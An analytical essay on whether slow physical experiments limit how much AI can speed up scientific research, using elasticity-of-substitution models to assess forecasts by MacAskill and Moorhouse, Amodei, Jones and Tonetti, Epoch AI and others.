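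### A formula for thinking and experiments

These figures come from a production function, a formula for how much output a given quantity of each input yields. Economists often use this one, which assumes that the elasticity stays the same whatever the quantities:

*Y* = (*aC*^*r* + (1 − *a*)*E*^*r*)^(1/*r*), where *r* = (*s* − 1)/*s*

Here *Y* is the speed of research, *C* is the amount of cognitive effort, *E* is the amount of experimentation and *s* is the elasticity of substitution. The weight *a*, between 0 and 1, determines how much cognitive effort counts at the start. If *C* and *E* both start at 1, so does *Y*.

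When *s* is below 1, *r* is negative, so *C*^*r* shrinks towards zero as thinking grows. With unlimited thinking, only the experimental term is left:

*Y* = (1 − *a*)^(1/*r*) × *E*

With *a* = 0.5 and *s* = 0.5, *r* is −1 and the ceiling is 0.5^(−1), or 2. With *s* = 0.8, *r* is −0.25 and the ceiling is 0.5^(−4), or 16. At *s* = 1 the formula becomes *C*^0.5 × *E*^0.5, which has no ceiling. Every hundredfold increase in thinking then makes research ten times faster, even with no new laboratories.

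| Elasticity (*s*) | Speed with 1,000 times the thinking | Speed with 10 million times the thinking | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 8.3 | 15 | 16 |
| 0.9 | 17 | 128 | 512 |
| 1 | 32 | 3,162 | None |

At *s* = 0.5 the formula is Amdahl's law, with *a* as the share of the project that speeds up, so it describes a project in which thinking and experiments take turns and the amount of each is fixed. If better thinking can also reduce the number of experiments, *s* is higher. In a laboratory where the instruments already run day and night and good ideas are already waiting to be tested, more thinking of the same kind adds almost nothing, and *s* is close to zero.

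### Where the replies enter the formula

Robots, cloud labs and parallel experiments raise *E*. Once thinking is abundant, *Y* is proportional to *E*, so doubling the number of experiments doubles the speed of research.

Choosing experiments better makes each one more informative, which has the same effect as raising *E*. If every experiment became six times as informative, the ceiling at *s* = 0.5 would rise from 2 to 12. Six is the median acceleration factor for self-driving laboratories, though the gain over a scientist's own choices is probably smaller.

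Simulation can enter the model in two ways. If computed results make it somewhat easier to do without experiments in general, *s* rises. If they are as good as real results, they become a substitute for *E* that grows with computing power, and the ceiling disappears. Simulation has come close to replacing experiments for some questions about molecules and crystals but not for most questions about patients, so a mixed case is more realistic. If simulation completely takes over half of the experimental work, the weight on real experiments falls from 0.5 to 0.25, and the ceiling rises from 2 to 4 at *s* = 0.5, or from 16 to 256 at *s* = 0.8.

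The formula does not account for steps that depend on the results of earlier ones, so it counts extra laboratories in full even where only one can work on a project at a time. Forecasts that use it can therefore be too optimistic about any single project even when they are right about research as a whole.

### A century of progress in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse begin with a model that has no experiments in it:

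growth rate of technology = α × *S*^0.75 × *A*^(−2.4)

*S* is total research effort, *A* is the level of technology and α is a constant. The exponent 0.75 allows for duplicated work, so 100 times the effort gives only about 32 times the progress. The exponent −2.4 allows for ideas getting harder to find. Both values follow economists' earlier work on the whole economy since 1930, although 0.75 is largely an assumption.

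In this model, research effort that grows by 4% a year makes technology grow by 1.25% a year. A century of such progress in a decade requires technology to grow ten times as fast. Effort must first jump by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), or 21.5, and then grow by 40% a year, which multiplies it by another 29 over ten years, for a total increase of about 620-fold. If effort rises smoothly instead of jumping, it has to roughly double every year, a 1,024-fold increase over the decade. This is why the paper gives the requirement as 600-fold in one place and roughly 1,000-fold in another.

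MacAskill and Moorhouse then allow for experiments and equipment by requiring ten times more thinking, or 10,000 times more in total. In a footnote, they split research effort into cognitive effort (*C*) and physical labour and equipment (*P*), with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and combine them as *C*^0.7 × *P*^0.3. This is the production function above with *s* = 1. If *P* does not grow, a 600-fold rise in research effort takes 600^(1/0.7), or about 9,300, times as much thinking, so the tenfold allowance is reasonable on that assumption.

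However, the evidence behind it is thin. The weight of 0.7 comes from US figures showing that labour accounts for about 70% of spending on research and development. Spending shares indicate *a*, how much each input counts now, but they don't show *s*, how well one input could replace the other. The paper offers no separate evidence that *s* is 1.

The paper compares the 10,000-fold requirement with how much AI research effort might grow in the ten years after it matches human effort. It gives two different totals for the conservative scenario. In the table, algorithms become 10,000 times more efficient and computing power for running AI grows 1,000-fold, for a total of ten million (10^7). The text that draws the conclusion gives ten billion. The table must be right, because its growth rate of five times a year also gives about ten million over a decade, and the text uses 10^7 elsewhere. The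 total for the aggressive scenario is a hundred trillion in both places.

Correcting the error reduces the safety margin from a factor of a million to a factor of a thousand, which is still ample if *s* is 1 and AI grows as the scenario assumes. However, the web version of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* cautions that further scaling may bring much smaller improvements in AI than it has so far.

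### When the allowance is too small

Multiplying *C* can make up for missing experiments only if no ceiling prevents it. The next table changes only the elasticity, keeping the weight on thinking at 0.7 and the target at a 600-fold rise in research effort.

| Elasticity (*s*) | Thinking needed if experiments do not grow | Least growth in experiments, even with unlimited thinking | The same, per year for ten years |
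|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,300-fold | None | None |
| 0.9 | About 120,000-fold | None | None |
| 0.8 | No amount is enough | 4.9-fold | 17% |
| 0.7 | No amount is enough | 36-fold | 43% |
| 0.5 | No amount is enough | 180-fold | 68% |
| 0.3 | No amount is enough | 358-fold | 80% |

At *s* = 0.9, the tenfold allowance is too small, but ten million times the thinking would still be plenty. The forecast fails below an elasticity of about 0.84, where a century of progress in a decade is impossible without more experiments or more informative ones, whether thinking increases ten million times or ten billion times.

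The problem is more serious the further the true value lies below 0.84. At 0.8, a fivefold increase in experimentation would be enough, and better selection might provide much of it. At 0.5, experimentation would have to grow by 68% every year for ten years, and there is no sign that laboratory capacity in general is growing that fast.

MacAskill and Moorhouse give three arguments that physical limits will not be so severe. One is that fast fields can make up for slow ones. This is true of total progress, but the fields are not interchangeable. Someone with heart failure gains little from a century of progress in mathematics unless it leads to a treatment, which would need a trial. They also concede in a footnote that a field's share of the economy can shrink as it gets more productive, if people do not buy much more of what it makes. As part of the same argument, they expect slow fields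 to gain from theory, simulation and the reuse of old data, which would raise *s*.

Their second argument is more relevant to the bottleneck. If experiments were the scarce input, it would be worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of human research to designing the most useful ones and analysing the results. Money and people would also move into running experiments, with AI systems managing the staff at first and robots taking over later. These changes would raise *E* or the yield of each experiment, which is what is needed when the elasticity is low. It is unclear whether the increase would be 180-fold.

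The third argument is that AI researchers would have special advantages. They could train on a branch of mathematics for the equivalent of a million years, know many fields at once, or work on one problem for thousands of human lifetimes. These advantages mostly raise *C*. Near the ceiling, raising *C* helps little unless it leads to better experiments or new ways to measure things.

The paper's treatment of serial dependence is less optimistic than its conclusion. A footnote, based on a suggestion by the economist Phil Trammell, supposes that a growing population of AI researchers first does the work that is easy to divide up, until almost all that remains is waiting for experiments that have to run one after another. Each tenfold increase in research effort then adds the same amount to the rate of progress. Ten million times the effort raises the growth of technology from 1.5% a year to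 19.6%, about 13 times as fast. That is only just above the tenfold target, and the calculation leaves out the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. With that included, the footnote says, the case "no longer seems clear". The slip in the totals matters here, since ten billion times the effort would have given an 18-fold speed-up.

### Amodei's tenfold estimate for biology

Amodei guesses, without using a production function, that AI could make biology at least ten times faster. He bases this on his reading of how major discoveries happen. The limit is the minimum time needed to run experiments and build equipment, multiplied by the number of attempts that logic cannot replace. He gives no figure for either. He notes that a few people have made many of the discoveries. He also notes that successful projects have often been small and cheap, or afterthoughts that nobody considered promising,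 which he takes as a sign that ingenuity was scarcer than resources.

Amodei argues that clinical trials would be less of an obstacle if drugs worked better. Many trials are large and slow because the drug barely works, and a small effect takes many patients to detect. The number of patients needed falls roughly with the square of the effect, so a drug with three times the effect needs about a ninth as many. Amodei notes that the mRNA vaccines against Covid-19 won approval in nine months and thinks two months would have been possible. He expects delays of about a year per drug, with many drugs in development at once.

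The vaccine trials were fast partly because so many people were catching the disease that results came in quickly. For a slow disease, a stronger drug would reduce the number of patients a trial needs much more than it would reduce the trial's length. The late-stage trial of rentosertib follows each patient for 52 weeks, which would take up the whole year by itself.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, argues that Amodei's tenfold estimate is too low. In the production function, with equal weights and a fixed number of experiments, raising the elasticity from 0.77 to 0.87 is enough to raise the ceiling from ten to 100. The ceiling would also reach 100 if the elasticity stayed at 0.77 but robots and better selection made experimentation ten times as productive. No existing data on laboratory research could distinguish an elasticity of 0.77 from one of 0.87, so the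 data cannot show whether tenfold or a hundredfold is the better guess.

Amodei doubts a hundredfold speed-up because repeated attempts take time, which the formula does not include. Anyone who disagrees with him therefore has to argue that researchers could manage with fewer attempts or make each one much shorter, since adding laboratories would not be enough.

### Weak links in the economy

Some economists assume a much lower elasticity. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) divide production into many tasks, assume that all are essential, and use an elasticity of 0.3 between them. They call the tasks "weak links" because the scarcest one limits total output.

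The first calculation assumes that machines become infinitely good at one group of tasks while everything else stays the same. Output then rises to the ceiling given by the production function, with the group's share of spending in place of *a*. Software is about 2% of the US economy, so infinitely productive software would raise output by less than 1%. Cognitive work is perhaps a third, and making all of it infinitely productive would raise output by less than 20%. Even if machines did 95% of all tasks infinitely well, output would be only 3.6 times as high.

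Two kinds of evidence support the figure of 0.3. Most studies of how easily machines replace workers find elasticities well below 1. An average across many such studies is 0.3, and newer ones find 0.4 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat these as upper limits, because the studies also capture machines taking over new tasks, which makes replacement look easier. They also point to computers' share of income in the US private business sector, which fell from 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even though a chip now has 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. If computing could easily have replaced other inputs, that share would have risen.

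In the fuller version of the model, machines also take over tasks in research. New ideas improve the machines, which then take over more tasks, so growth speeds up, but slowly. If AI continues the historical pattern, incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than if growth stayed constant. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth explodes, but not until around 2060.

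The model is relevant to the experimental bottleneck mainly because it shows how much a few unautomated tasks can matter, but its numbers are harder to apply. The scarce input is human labour on tasks that machines cannot yet do well. A robot that learns to run experiments therefore removes a weak link, but the model leaves out the hours that cells spend in an incubator. Its elasticity describes tasks across the economy, and the value for research could differ. Its history of automation is based partly on ChatGPT's answers about which tasks machines had taken over and when, a step that Jones and Tonetti themselves call "heroic".

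In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Charles Jones describes a weak link in research, where computers invert matrices quickly but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. He concludes that growth will accelerate only once the vast majority of such links are gone. Defenders of fast progress expect AI to take over choosing hypotheses fairly soon. If it does, physical experiments will be among the remaining weak links.

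The economist Benjamin Jones applies the same idea to individual fields in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025). In his framework, the speed-up depends on the share of research tasks that AI performs, how productive AI is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are, which correspond roughly to *a*, *C* and *s*. The framework covers fields from cancer treatment to software design, and Jones wants researchers to measure the three quantities in each. This is better than using a single elasticity for all of science, because simulation can replace far more experiments in some fields than in others.

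### Models of AI takeoff

A second group of models estimates how quickly AI could improve itself. In these models, an experiment is a test run of a new algorithm on computer chips. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) credit Tom Davidson's 2023 model of AI takeoff as an early formal model of this kind. Davidson's model follows the growth of computing power and the gradual automation of tasks, both in AI research and in the wider economy. Tasks that AI cannot yet do hold back the rest, so the bottleneck again depends on how easily one task can substitute for another.

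Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, built *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation and the economy. The lower the model's elasticity of substitution between labour tasks, the more the unautomated tasks hold back growth. Unlike the simple formula, *GATE* lets workers change jobs, so as AI takes over some tasks, they move to the others and relieve the shortage there. The standard version assumes they move without friction, which its developers say may make the forecast too aggressive. In science, the equivalent is theorists and data analysts moving to the laboratory bench, which would take time.

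In a passage quoted in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Epoch also says there is "no good estimate" of the main parameter, which is how strongly experiments and insight depend on each other in AI research. For comparison, it cites a study of US manufacturing that put the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital at 0.7. An elasticity that low in AI research would stop AI from accelerating its own progress for long without more chips. But factories are a poor guide to research, and a counter-argument is that the ratio of computing power to researchers in AI has already changed by orders of magnitude without either becoming a hard limit, as one of them should have if the elasticity were far below 1.

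### Estimates from AI companies

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) is the most direct attempt to measure the elasticity of substitution between computing and labor in research. It uses data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, when computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. The elasticity is 2 if companies use 2% more computing per employee when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing.

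The result depends on what counts as an input. When Whitfill and Wu used total research computing, the elasticity was 2.58, so computing and researchers could easily replace each other. They then used the number of experiments a company could run at nearly the scale of its largest models. Those models grew so fast that each such experiment became more expensive, even as computing got cheaper. With this input, the elasticity was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

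Both results rest on weak data. The dataset has only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu didn't know how much computing each company used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of the amount used for training, based on a 2024 press report about OpenAI. This assumption is especially damaging to the second estimate because it forces the number of large experiments to be constant. Some of the wages and computing prices are also rough reconstructions.

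Studies from 2026 have not resolved the matter:

- Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, call the evidence on computing power mixed. They report estimates suggesting that, once AI fully automates AI research, progress could become ten times faster within about a year and a half, but only if no other bottleneck appears. They found no direct evidence on how far slow processes, such as training runs of three months or more, would hold it back.
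- Cunningham and colleagues calculate that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each one-point gain on an index of AI capabilities raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. Their rough estimate of the actual figure is 9%, based on how much AI speeds up engineers' work, though it has been rising. A shortage of computing for experiments could push it down again.
- *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) assumes an elasticity below 1 between research tasks but leaves out the computing needed for experiments, and says that this could still be a bottleneck.

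### Why these estimates may not apply to wet laboratories

Even a reliable elasticity for AI research would be a poor guide to chemistry or biology. The data cover a decade in which computing became abundant and researchers relatively scarce, whereas forecasts of AI-driven science concern a future in which thinking becomes abundant and experiments scarce. The production function applies the same elasticity to both cases, but the data provide no test of that assumption, least of all for a ten-millionfold change.

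AI experiments are also easier to replace or expand than biological ones. A company can try an idea on a small model and extrapolate to a large one, and Chan and colleagues think that better extrapolation methods could reduce the need for large experiments. Biologists similarly test drugs on cells in a dish, but these tests are often poor predictors of how a drug will work in patients. An AI company can also switch chips from running AI researchers to running their experiments within hours, whereas a pharmaceutical company can't relieve a shortage of laboratory mice by reallocating chips.

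Because of these differences, the elasticity is probably lower in wet laboratories than in AI research. Chan and colleagues also expect progress in areas such as biology to depend more on feedback from the real world, which can be slow, noisy or expensive. Any estimate of how much lower the elasticity is would be a guess, and the gap surely varies between fields.

With an elasticity below 1, the formula also limits how much extra experiments can speed up research without extra thinking. At *s* = 0.5 and equal weights, 800 times as many experiments would only double the speed of research. Drug companies gained very little from an increase in screening throughput of about that size, which is a weak hint that *s* is low. But low predictive validity could explain the small gains at any elasticity, so we can't infer *s* from this episode.

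A better estimate would need records of how laboratories changed their mix of scientists and experiments when either became much cheaper. Automated laboratories could supply such records if they published their spending on staff, computing and experiments.

### People and organisations

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) that the pace of its effects will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on what the technology can do. In science, the slow changes would include hospitals joining trials, regulators accepting new kinds of evidence and universities training people to work with automated equipment. Chan and colleagues, who take the prospect of an intelligence explosion very seriously, also acknowledge that superhuman AI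 might not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time.

Institutions would be a third input in the production function, with an elasticity of their own. If thinking, experiments and institutions had equal weights and an elasticity of 0.5, unlimited thinking alone would make research 1.5 times as fast. Unlimited thinking and experiments together would make it three times as fast, and any further gain would have to come from institutions.
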